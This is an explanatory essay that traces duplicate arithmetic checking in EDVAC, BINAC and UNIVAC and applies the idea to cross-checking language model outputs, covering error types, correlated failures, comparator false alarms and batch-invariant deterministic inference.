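# Duplicate checking in early computers and the cross-checking of AI outputs

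## How EDVAC and UNIVAC checked arithmetic by doing it twice

Duplicate checking catches errors in a computation by having two separate units carry out the same calculation. A comparator (whatever decides whether two results count as the same) checks the answers against each other, and the work continues only if they match. Several of the first electronic computers used this method, including EDVAC, the Electronic Discrete Variable Automatic Computer, which the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania designed in the 1940s for the U.S. Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. EDVAC had two arithmetic units, although one could have done the calculations alone. Both performed every addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the machine stopped if their results differed in even a single digit.

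People now use the same idea on language models, the AI systems that write text. They ask one model the same question twice, or ask two different models, and compare the answers. This is harder than comparing arithmetic results because a model can word a correct answer in many ways, so two correct answers may not match. Two runs of one model may also share a mistake, so matching answers can still be wrong. Arithmetic doesn't have the first problem and has the second only in some cases, so it is easier to start with.

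### Why the tubes needed checking

Early electronic computers switched their signals with vacuum tubes, which weakened with age and sometimes failed without warning. Norman Taylor, an engineer on MIT's Whirlwind I computer, gave good figures on these failures at a meeting in December 1951, published in the Joint AIEE-IRE Computer Conference's *Review of Electronic Digital Computers* (1952). Whirlwind was running at about the time EDVAC went into service. It had 4,450 tubes, most of which had been in their sockets for about 8,000 hours, and the engineers had removed 616 of them, or about one every thirteen hours. They had also replaced 514 crystal diodes, so a tube or diode needed replacing about every seven hours of running.

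A tube could be replaced without ever having caused a wrong answer. Taylor distinguished parts that deteriorate slowly, which engineers can find in tests and replace in time, from sudden failures such as an intermittent joint, which they usually can't predict. Tests can also miss an intermittent joint, because it may spoil one digit and then conduct normally twenty minutes later, when the technician runs the test program.

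EDVAC was somewhat smaller, with 3,563 tubes and 8,000 diodes. According to Army survey figures reprinted in Godfrey and Hendry's *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, it ran for an average of eight hours between errors, long enough for about 33 million additions at its average speed. An error was therefore very unlikely in any single addition but a real risk in a long calculation.

Much of the laboratory's work was for firing tables, which gunners use to aim, and each table needed many trajectories. Numerical integration computes a trajectory in small steps, each starting from the figures the previous step produced, so one wrong digit near the beginning affects everything after it. A person with a desk calculator needed about four hours for a conventional artillery trajectory and might notice a figure that looked odd. EDVAC needed about 30 seconds, according to *Electronic Computers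 Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), the U.S. Army's history of its early machines, and nobody was reading the intermediate figures at that speed.

### One addition in EDVAC

EDVAC's fast memory held 1,024 words of 44 binary digits each. It stored them as sound pulses travelling through tubes of mercury, which the engineers called tanks. Each of the 128 long tanks held eight words. When a pulse reached the far end of a tank, a circuit amplified it and fed it back in at the start, so a word kept going round for as long as the program needed it.

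An instruction was also a word. Its first four digits named the operation, and the other forty made up four addresses of ten digits each. Take an instruction to add the number at address 100 to the number at address 200, put the sum at address 300, and look for the next instruction at address 401. The steps ran like this:

1. A unit called the dispatcher decoded the instruction and held on to it while the machine carried it out.
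2. The memory circuits selected the right tanks and waited for the two numbers to come round. Short tanks, each one word long, held the numbers during the arithmetic.
3. Both arithmetic units received the two numbers as trains of pulses, one digit per microsecond, with the sign first and then the least significant digit. Each unit formed its own sum.
4. The comparator checked the two sums digit for digit.
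5. If every digit agreed, the sum went to address 300 and the dispatcher moved on to address 401. If any digit differed, the machine stopped and showed the operator an "abnormal halt".

The Moore School considered several methods of checking arithmetic. According to a U.S. Army history published more than a decade after the design, the designers settled on two identical units working simultaneously, with comparisons at five points, as the most satisfactory method once they took maintenance into account. The history doesn't explain why maintenance would favour this method. One plausible reason is that a mismatch at a particular point shows the technician roughly where to look, and that identical units can share drawings and spare parts. The survey that Godfrey and Hendry reprint confirms the two simultaneous units and the halt, but doesn't give the number of comparison points.

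The second arithmetic unit seems to have added very little time. A memory access took between 48 and 384 microseconds, with an average of 216, depending on where the word was in its tank. The survey lists an addition at 192 microseconds at the shortest, 1,536 at the longest and 864 on average. Each figure is exactly four times the matching access time, and an addition needs four accesses: two to fetch the numbers, one to store the sum and one to fetch the next instruction. Waiting for the mercury memory therefore accounts for the whole published time of an addition. Since the second unit worked alongside the first, the check required extra equipment and the labour of keeping it running.

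The comparison did not cover EDVAC's memory. The memory came in two identical cabinets, but each held its own 512 words, not a copy of the other's. If a digit changed while a word was circulating, both arithmetic units received the changed word, computed on it correctly and agreed. The U.S. Army mentions other checks, including circuits that detected forbidden instructions and pulses in the blank intervals reserved for switching. The National Bureau of Standards designed equipment for preparing programs that used the same principle as the arithmetic check. A machine retyped each character from a first tape, a verifier compared the two versions, and a mismatch lit a lamp and locked the equipment. But neither the history nor the survey lists any check on numbers already in the memory.

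### A decision that could have gone the other way

The EDVAC that the Moore School later built, with its duplicate arithmetic, was very different from the one described in von Neumann (1945), *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. Histories often credit EDVAC's design to the mathematician John von Neumann because of that report. Godfrey and Hendry compare the two machines in detail. Von Neumann's design, which was never built, had 32-digit words, 8,192 words of memory and one central arithmetic unit, and made no provision for detecting sums that were too large for a word. The Moore School's team designed its own machine, with 44-digit words, a much smaller memory and the second arithmetic unit.

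At a conference at Aberdeen Proving Ground on 9 October 1946, the Moore School offered the Army three designs. EDVAC I was a simple binary machine that had no internal checking and left division to the programmer. EDVAC II was a decimal machine with automatic checking and all four arithmetic operations built in. EDVAC III also had a floating decimal point and four times the memory. The conference chose a hybrid, EDVAC 1.5, which added automatic division and automatic checking to the simple binary machine. The Army's representatives and their advisers, including von Neumann, gave up the decimal arithmetic and the large memory but kept the checking, which suggests that people in 1946 had little trust in the circuits.

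The distrust was justified. The Moore School delivered EDVAC in August 1949, but it began limited work only in late 1951. The U.S. Army attributes the delay largely to marginal circuits, which barely worked, and says the design contained very few logical errors. Even when the machine was running well, technicians tested it at the start of every eight-hour shift. Duplicate checking never replaced testing, because comparing results catches an error during a calculation but gives no warning of the next one.

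### BINAC and UNIVAC

J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the work at the Moore School, left in 1946 to start a computer company. Their first machine, BINAC, took duplicate checking further than EDVAC did. It had two complete processors, each with its own memory, which ran the same program in step while circuits compared them. The comparison could therefore expose a digit that had changed in one memory, whereas EDVAC's two arithmetic units would both have computed with the wrong digit.

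Their next machine, UNIVAC, which went to work for the U.S. Bureau of the Census in March 1951, duplicated much less. *The UNIVAC system* (Eckert, Weiner and colleagues, 1951) describes two copies of the parts that did arithmetic: the four registers that held numbers during a calculation, the adder, the counter that controlled multiplication and division, and the circuit that compared the size and sign of numbers. (The paper calls this last circuit the "comparator", but it did not compare the duplicates.) They also duplicated some of the control circuits and the amplifier through which all data passed on the way to and from memory. They checked the memory itself with parity, which was much cheaper than duplicating it.

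A parity check adds one digit to each stored character. UNIVAC's code used six digits for each character and a seventh, the odd-even digit, which the machine set so that the total number of ones was always odd. The code 101000 has two ones, so the seventh digit is 1 and the total is three. The code 101100 already has three, so the seventh digit is 0. If any one of the seven digits changes, the total becomes even, and a circuit that counts ones can detect the error without a second copy for comparison. Requiring an odd total also exposes a dead channel, because a channel that delivers no pulses gives a total of zero, which is even. The check misses an error that changes two digits in one character, because the total is still odd.

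This circuit checked every character that passed through the central amplifier. UNIVAC also interrupted its work every five seconds to send the entire contents of the memory through the circuit, and stopped if it found a discrepancy. Based on timings from Eckert and colleagues, reading all 1,000 words would take about 40 milliseconds, under one per cent of the machine's time. The sweep presumably mattered most for words that the program had not used for a while, since it could catch one bad digit before a second one in the same character hid it. A third, simpler check used a circuit to count the characters in each block on magnetic tape, which had to total 720.

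Parity works for memory because a memory should return what was put in, so a parity digit computed on the way in should still be right on the way out. It is harder to use for arithmetic because an adder produces new digits, and the parity of a sum does not follow from the parity of the two numbers added. In binary, 01 plus 01 is 10, while 01 plus 10 is 11. Each number added has a single one, but the first sum has one and the second has two. The carry causes this difference, so a parity check on an adder has to account for the carries, and finding them means repeating much of the addition. This makes a second adder a reasonable alternative.

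### The case for leaving the checks out

Some engineers thought this duplication wasted tubes. At the Institute of Radio Engineers' convention in New York in March 1953, Eckert (1953), in *Checking circuits and diagnostic routines*, compared checking circuits inside the machine with diagnostic programs that operators run from outside. He traced both back through UNIVAC, BINAC and ENIAC to mechanical calculators. The Whirlwind group presented the other approach at the same convention. Daggett and Rich (1953), in *Diagnostic Programs and Marginal Checking in Whirlwind I Computer*, reported that marginal checking greatly reduced their machine's failure rate. In marginal checking, engineers shift the voltages in a circuit while a test program runs. Weakening tubes fail under the shifted voltages while healthy ones keep working, so engineers can replace the weak tubes before they cause errors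 in real work.

The fullest argument against built-in checks came from the same project two years earlier. In *The Whirlwind I computer*, Everett (1951) explained that the designers had given Whirlwind a complete check on data transfers between its parts, partly as an experiment, and that they would leave it out of a new machine. Checking everything would have required a great deal of extra equipment and made the machine substantially slower. He wrote that what they learned from the detailed checks was "not enough to warrant the expense of building and maintaining" them. His argument assumed a reliable machine, one that works at least 95 per cent of the time and runs for five to ten hours, or about a billion operations, between random failures.

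Everett also objected that stopping when an error is detected doesn't help in jobs such as air traffic control, because a person is unlikely to be able to take over in an emergency. Whirlwind's builders meant it for such jobs. For this work he preferred three or more identical machines with majority rule, so that the system could keep running if one machine was wrong. He still wanted to keep checks that catch programming errors, such as numbers too large for the machine or instructions that don't exist, because "programmers make many mistakes".

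Checking circuits also break. Wild (1956), in *Description of a Method of Checking*, an internal IBM memorandum, thought checking circuitry was probably "as likely to cause errors as the circuitry it checks", and wanted as little of it as would still give a complete check. He was clearly right about the number of halts, because a second arithmetic unit roughly doubles the tubes that can cause a disagreement, and half of the resulting halts will come from faults in the unit added only for checking.

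Whirlwind's record is less favourable to Everett than his conclusion suggests. In his paper at the Joint AIEE-IRE Computer Conference, Taylor reports that marginal checking caught between 50 and 70 per cent of failures. The rest occurred during use, and the machine broke down in the middle of somebody's work about once every three days. Whether that is tolerable depends on the work. New measurements may soon replace a bad number in a control system, but a firing table is printed with the error in it. For the Ballistic Research Laboratory, a halt was a nuisance but a silent error was much worse, and it is hard to see how tests at the start of each shift could have ruled out silent errors from an intermittent joint. Everett may well have been right about Whirlwind, but that would not make the Moore School wrong about EDVAC.

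### What the method takes for granted

EDVAC's check rested on some conditions that its designers hardly needed to mention, because arithmetic circuits come so close to meeting them.

Both units must start from the same numbers. In EDVAC they did, because both read from the same memory. If one unit had received a different number, the comparison would have stopped the machine even though both had added correctly.

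Duplicate checking also requires each calculation to have exactly one right result. Two correct additions of the same numbers always give the same digits, so the comparator can treat any difference as a sign of a fault. This held even when the machine had to round, as in most divisions, because the two units were copies and rounded by the same rule. A false alarm, in which the comparator reported a difference between two acceptable results, could come only from a fault in the comparator itself.

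The two units must also fail independently, which provides most of the protection. Suppose each unit makes one random error in every hundred million additions, a figure made up for convenience. At EDVAC's average speed, a machine with a single unit would then store a wrong sum about once a day without anyone knowing. A machine with two units would halt about twice a day, and would store a wrong sum only if both units made an error on the same addition and produced the same wrong sum. If their errors are independent, both would err on the same addition once in ten thousand trillion additions, or about once in 270,000 years at the same speed.

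If one error in a thousand has a shared cause, such as a dip in the power supply that disturbs both units in the same way, the comparison will miss an error roughly every 1,000 days. The average time between undetected errors then falls from 270,000 years to under three. In his case for three machines, Everett reckoned that if each was out of action 2 per cent of the time, all three would be out together for only four minutes a year. That figure comes from multiplying 2 per cent by itself twice, which is also valid only if the machines fail independently.

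Identical units have the same design, so if the engineers had made a logical mistake in EDVAC's adder, both adders would have produced the same wrong sum. The two units also run the same program. Suppose a programmer wants the distance that an object falls in four seconds, ignoring air resistance. The formula is half of 32 feet per second squared, multiplied by the square of the time, which gives 256 feet. The programmer forgets the half. Both units multiply 4 by 4 to get 16, then multiply 16 by 32 to get 512, and the comparator finds no difference at either step. The machine stores 512, which is twice the right answer, even though both multiplications were correct. A third unit would also have produced 512. This is a false agreement, in which both units give the same wrong answer and the comparison detects no error.

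### How a language model picks its words

Even in normal operation, a language model does not meet the condition that there is one right result. The model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each new token, it uses all the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. The software turns these scores into probabilities, chooses one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next token.

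The usual rule for turning logits into probabilities is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice. Suppose somebody asks how many minutes there are in two hours, and suppose that only three first tokens are in the running: "120" with a logit of 3, "There" with 2 and "Two" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the leader pulls ahead and they become 87, 12 and 2. At 2 they even out, to 51, 31 and 19. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest logit.

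At any other temperature, the software draws at random according to the probabilities, using a pseudo-random generator. This is a procedure that produces a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the software lays the three probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.50 falls in the stretch for "120", and the full answer may be "120 minutes". With another seed, the draw might be 0.80, which picks "There". The next scores then depend on a text that begins with "There", and the answer may be "There are 120 minutes in two hours".

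Both answers are right, and neither computation went wrong, but EDVAC's comparator would have signalled an abnormal halt at the first character. Correct results from EDVAC's adders never varied in this harmless way. A third run might wrongly answer "There are 100 minutes in two hours", and a digit-for-digit comparison would treat that error the same as the harmless difference. To separate the two cases, the comparator has to compare what the sentences mean.

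One response is to remove the randomness, either by fixing the seed so that the random draws repeat or by setting the temperature to zero so that there are no draws. Two runs can still differ, because the logits may shift slightly from run to run. The computer rounds numbers as it calculates, and the rounding can depend on which other requests it is processing at the same time (a system without that dependence is called batch invariant). Usually the shift is too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on a different text.

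## Which errors a second computation can catch

EDVAC's second arithmetic unit was there to catch one kind of error, a circuit failing in the middle of a calculation. A language model can give a wrong answer even when every circuit works, so anyone who checks one by computing twice should first decide which of four kinds of error the check is for. In an execution fault, the computer doesn't carry out the computation that the model and its settings specify. A sampling error is a wrong answer that most other runs of the same model on the same question would avoid. A systematic error is a wrong answer that the model gives on most runs. A specification error occurs when somebody misstates the task or leaves it ambiguous, so that a faithful computation gives the wrong result.

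### Execution faults

The closest modern equivalent of a failing vacuum tube is silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong result without any sign from the hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examines it in the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use. Error-correcting codes protect the memory, much as parity did in UNIVAC, and other detectors catch some faults elsewhere. But a result can still be corrupted by a fault in logic that no detector covers, the kind of fault UNIVAC's second adder was there to catch.

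Software also causes execution faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults on the servers running Claude in August and September 2025. One misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, and a few people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai characters in the middle of the answer. A compiler bug affected the step that picks out the most probable tokens, and could drop the most probable one. It appeared only in certain configurations and at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

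A rerun would have had a fair chance of exposing either of these faults. It would have been less useful against the third, which was in the software that assigns requests to servers. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of the requests for one model went to servers set up for much longer texts, and follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. A rerun sent to that server would have repeated the fault. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the damage users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

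### Sampling errors and systematic errors

One wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether a model would repeat it. Early in 2026 a tester at the startup Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get the car washed. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Eleven models got it right the first time. The tester then asked every model ten more times and posted the results as *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten runs, so its wrong answers were sampling errors, and a fresh run would probably have exposed them. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong all ten times. Their errors were systematic, and asking again would almost certainly have produced the same wrong answer. These models are now out of date, and one trick question is little evidence about models in general.

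Systematic errors also occur in scientific data analysis. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes three models that were asked to select genes from experimental results using a statistical threshold. The models gave nearly identical lists from run to run, yet some of those lists shared no genes with the selection made by a standard statistical method.

The value of a fresh run depends on how many errors are systematic, which is hard to measure. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. Depending on the model, an error on the second set was between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a success. The ratio for GPT-5.5 was 6.8. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the model rather than chance, but this doesn't follow, because differences in difficulty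 between questions can also produce such ratios. Suppose that a tenth of the questions are hard, and that on each run the model has a 40 per cent chance of getting a hard question wrong and a 1 per cent chance of getting an easy one wrong. The ratio is then about 9.5, even though the model gets each question right on most runs and all its errors are sampling errors.

A second run of the same model can repeat the first run's wrong answer. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that take images as input followed paths through 300 pictures, three times each, and answered with a sequence of colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases. Random guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

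*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer. In two families of open models, the larger versions made far fewer inconsistent errors than the small versions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend has continued, a fresh run catches a smaller share of the errors in newer models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that 48 per cent of highly consistent answers to a set of very hard science questions were wrong.

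A different model is the more natural check on these errors. In Tan and Sun's experiments, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where one model had made a self-consistent error. The figure excludes questions where the larger model gave that wrong answer only some of the time, so the real overlap was probably greater.

### Specification errors

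In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in the 1990s. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website collecting Erdős's problems, pointed out in an online discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Bloom thought it possible, though pure speculation, that Erdős had the harder version in mind both times and miswrote it. If so, recomputation could not have revealed the slip, because a rerun, another prover and the proof checker would all have worked from the sentence as Erdős wrote it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers, notes that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement,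 which may not be the problem that somebody intended.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Contributors have so far fixed 291 that didn't capture the intended problem. Sometimes the person writing the Lean version had mistranslated a clear sentence. Sometimes the original left out a condition that mathematicians would take for granted, or its author had misstated the problem. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when they look into the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. A suspiciously easy proof is therefore a useful sign that a statement may be faulty, but a person still has to read the original problem to check.

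Two systems can also expose an ambiguity by reading the task differently. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention another Erdős problem, number 741, part of which depends on what "density" means. An AI agent disproved it under one reading and proved it under another. If two systems had each used a different one of those readings, their contradictory results would have revealed the ambiguity.

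Often, though, models interpret a prompt the same way. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of 113 programming tasks in one benchmark depended on a requirement that the prompt didn't state and that most otherwise successful models skipped. *TestJack* counted a requirement as ambiguous only if most of those models skipped it, so the figure doesn't show how often models would interpret an unclear prompt differently. But it is good evidence that a second model can misread a task in the same way as the first.

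### Matching the check to the error

An exact rerun uses the same model, settings and seed, so a machine that is working correctly should produce the same tokens again. A fresh run uses the same model with a new seed. A checker can also put the question to a different model or test the answer itself, for instance by running a program the model wrote on cases with known results.

| Kind of error | Exact rerun on another machine | Fresh run of the same model | Different model | Test of the answer itself |
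|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution fault | Yes, unless both machines have the fault | Only if the fault changes the answer | Only if the fault changes the answer | Only if the fault makes the answer wrong |
| Sampling error | No, the same draws repeat it | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the test covers it |
| Systematic error | No | Rarely | Often, unless both models share the error | Yes, if the test covers it |
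| Specification error | No | Only if the runs read the task differently | Only if the models read the task differently | No, if the test contains the same mistake |

An exact rerun misses most wrong answers, but it is the only one of these checks that can find a fault that happened to leave the answer acceptable. Finding such a fault is useful because it may make the next answer wrong.

### How often both systems are wrong

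For the other comparisons, the main question is how often the second system will be wrong when the first one is. Suppose that the first system is wrong on a share $p_1$ of the inputs and the second on a share $p_2$. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share $p_1p_2$. The error correlation $r$ measures how far the errors fall on the same inputs beyond what chance predicts, with 0 for chance level. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the rate of joint failure:

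$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If each system scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the covariance of the two scores is the joint failure rate minus $p_1p_2$, and each square root is the standard deviation of one system's score. The second term is the covariance, written as the correlation times both standard deviations. The joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because every joint failure is one of the better system's errors.

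If one system is wrong on 10 per cent of 1,000 outputs and a second is wrong on 5 per cent, independent errors give 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 5 joint failures. With $r$ at 0.3, the second term of the formula is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 0.02, which adds about 20 more joint failures.

| Of 1,000 outputs | Independent errors | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Only the first wrong | 95 | 75 |
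| Only the second wrong | 45 | 25 |
| Both right | 855 | 875 |

If the two systems always give the same wrong answer when both fail, the check catches 95 of the first system's 100 errors when their errors are independent and 75 when the correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0.3. With these error rates, the systems can fail together at most 50 times, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.69, so 0.3 is closer to the maximum than it looks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models, so 0.3 isn't a pessimistic figure.

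Two systems' errors can be correlated even if the systems have no contact and make no systematic error. In the made-up example with hard and easy questions, two runs of the model have a correlation of about 0.29 because both are more likely to fail on the hard questions. Separately written programs can fail together for a similar reason. Specification errors also raise the correlation, but they show up in the figures only if people mark the answers against what they really wanted. If the answer key repeats the specification's mistake, those errors are not counted in $p_1$, $p_2$ or $r$.

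A second system that is less correlated with the first can still produce more joint failures if it is wrong more often. If we replace the second system with one that resembles the first much less, so that $r$ falls to 0.1, but that is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, the formula gives about 26 joint failures, one more than before.

Chen proves that with three or more systems, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three systems answer four questions, with A wrong on questions 1 and 2, and B wrong on 1 and 3. If C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is instead wrong on 2 and 3, they never all fail on the same question. In both cases, each system is wrong on half the questions and each pair fails together on one of the four, as expected if their errors were independent.

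### Wrong answers that differ, and right ones that do

A joint failure is a false agreement only if the two wrong answers match. Gorbett and his co-authors had models judge false claims as true or false. The only wrong answer was "true", so every joint failure was a false agreement. Open-ended questions have many possible wrong answers. If the right answer is 256 and the systems give 512 and 128, both have failed, but the comparator still reports a difference. The joint failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. If the wrong answers matched in 60 per cent of the 25 joint failures, 15 errors would escape and the check would catch 85 of the first system's 100. The 60 per cent figure is within the range from the picture-tracing experiment, but that experiment compared runs of one model, and two different models may match less often.

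So far the comparator has not flagged any pair of right answers. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the pairs that are both right differ in form, as "1/2" and "0.5" do, and that the comparator flags them all. With $r$ at 0.3, this adds about 88 false alarms to the 100 disagreements in which one system is wrong. Somebody then has to look at about 188 cases to find the first system's 75 exposed errors.

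The fivefold rise in joint failures barely affects the number of false alarms, which would have been about 86 with independent errors. A comparator that recognised most equivalent answers, and flagged only 1 per cent of the right pairs, would cut the false alarms from 88 to about 9 but leave the 25 joint failures unchanged. Instructions that make both systems answer in a fixed form can also reduce false alarms from harmless variation. Catching shared errors requires a second system that fails on different inputs, or a test that doesn't depend on a second system.

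The figure of 10 per cent is realistic for mathematics. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and passed no wrong ones. Another study in their survey found that such checkers rejected between 42 and 65 per cent of correct answers to general science questions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers. A difference as trivial as a full stop at the end of an answer could cause a rejection.

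The obvious response is a more lenient comparator, but it can let real errors through. One of Xin's checkers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01 per cent. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. If the first system gave 10,001 and the second gave the correct answer, 10,000, this checker would pass the pair even though only the first system had failed. The joint failure rate is an upper limit on missed errors only if the comparator never passes a pair in which just one system failed.

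A language model can be an even worse comparator. In the experiment that produced the 10.4 per cent figure, a model-based checker passed 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones. If those rates applied to the 1,000 outputs, with $r$ at 0.3 and matching wrong answers, the check would catch about 50 of the first system's 100 errors instead of 75, and false alarms would rise to about 142.

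## Making a model give the same output twice

For a language model, the closest equivalent to EDVAC's check is an exact rerun in which the comparator accepts only identical text. This avoids judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But a mismatch indicates a fault only if a working system would produce the same text twice, and on most servers a language model doesn't.

### Sampling, rounding and server load

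Some of the variation is deliberate, and a fixed seed or a temperature of zero should remove it. On a shared server, though, a fixed seed may not be enough. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. Seeded outputs repeated when every request in the batch sampled tokens by the same method, but changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different one.

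Even with the random draws under control, a model's output can still vary because rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of each result. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real machines work in binary, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, includes a short program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A model computes each of its logits from a great many such sums.

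EDVAC's two units rounded too, but they did the same steps in the same order. The usual explanation for why a GPU would change the order is that it has many cores working at once. If each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which core finished first.

Parallel hardware and rounding can together make the output of some programs vary between runs, but Thinking Machines points out that the operations a language model uses to produce text don't need to work this way. Multiplying the same two large matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives bitwise identical results. That test involves just as much parallelism and rounding, so they can't be the whole explanation.

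The remaining cause is the batch, the set of requests from different people that a server processes together. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work according to how many requests there are. Suppose each request needs a sum of 100 numbers. When there are many requests, each core can add one request's 100 numbers from start to finish. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into five groups of 20 and add the five subtotals at the end. Both methods are correct, but they add in different orders and can round differently. The software may also switch to another kernel when the batch grows, as Xin and Feng's group describes, and two kernels may round the same sum differently.

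The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see. The server is deterministic in the sense that it would give exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user sees answers that vary. This also happens on servers that use chips other than GPUs, since they work in batches too.

### Eighty answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8 per cent of the time.

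All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but an EDVAC-style comparator would have halted on it.

The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The hardest part was attention, the operation in which the model draws on all the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, and into a different number of parts in another batch. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed part size of 256, so it always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

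The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A standard server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard server.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the answers agreed for 102 tokens before they split. It examined token probabilities in four models small enough to run on one GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from batch to batch, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. Much of a text consists of tokens that the model is nearly certain about, and rounding can't change those. It can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely, which happens more often in a longer answer.

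Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three different loads. The text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. On an ordinary server, a comparator that required identical text would have raised an alarm on about 60 per cent of the problems, nearly always because only the wording or working had changed.

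### Writing fast and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server, including those that don't need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SGLang with 11 requests running at once. The server produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. When one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the deterministic mode, and its speed fell to 415.

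Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on the batch rarely changing a token. They ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two outputs usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. Catching that difference early therefore prevents the later ones. Checking tokens also takes much less work than writing them, because the model needs a separate pass to write each token but can check a whole stretch in one pass.

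The procedure runs like this:

1. The server writes a few tokens, say three, with its ordinary fast kernels and in whatever batch happens to be running. It doesn't show them to the user yet.
2. It runs a verification pass over those tokens. This pass always has the same size (the server fills any gap with dummy tokens), so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The verification pass yields its own choice of token at each position. If all three match, the server releases them, along with a fourth that the pass has produced on the way.
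4. If the second token differs, the server keeps the first, takes the verifier's version of the second and throws away the third, which followed from the wrong text. It then carries on writing from there.

The server also overwrites its stored intermediate results with those from the verification pass, because small differences between the two could affect later tokens even if the tokens so far had matched.

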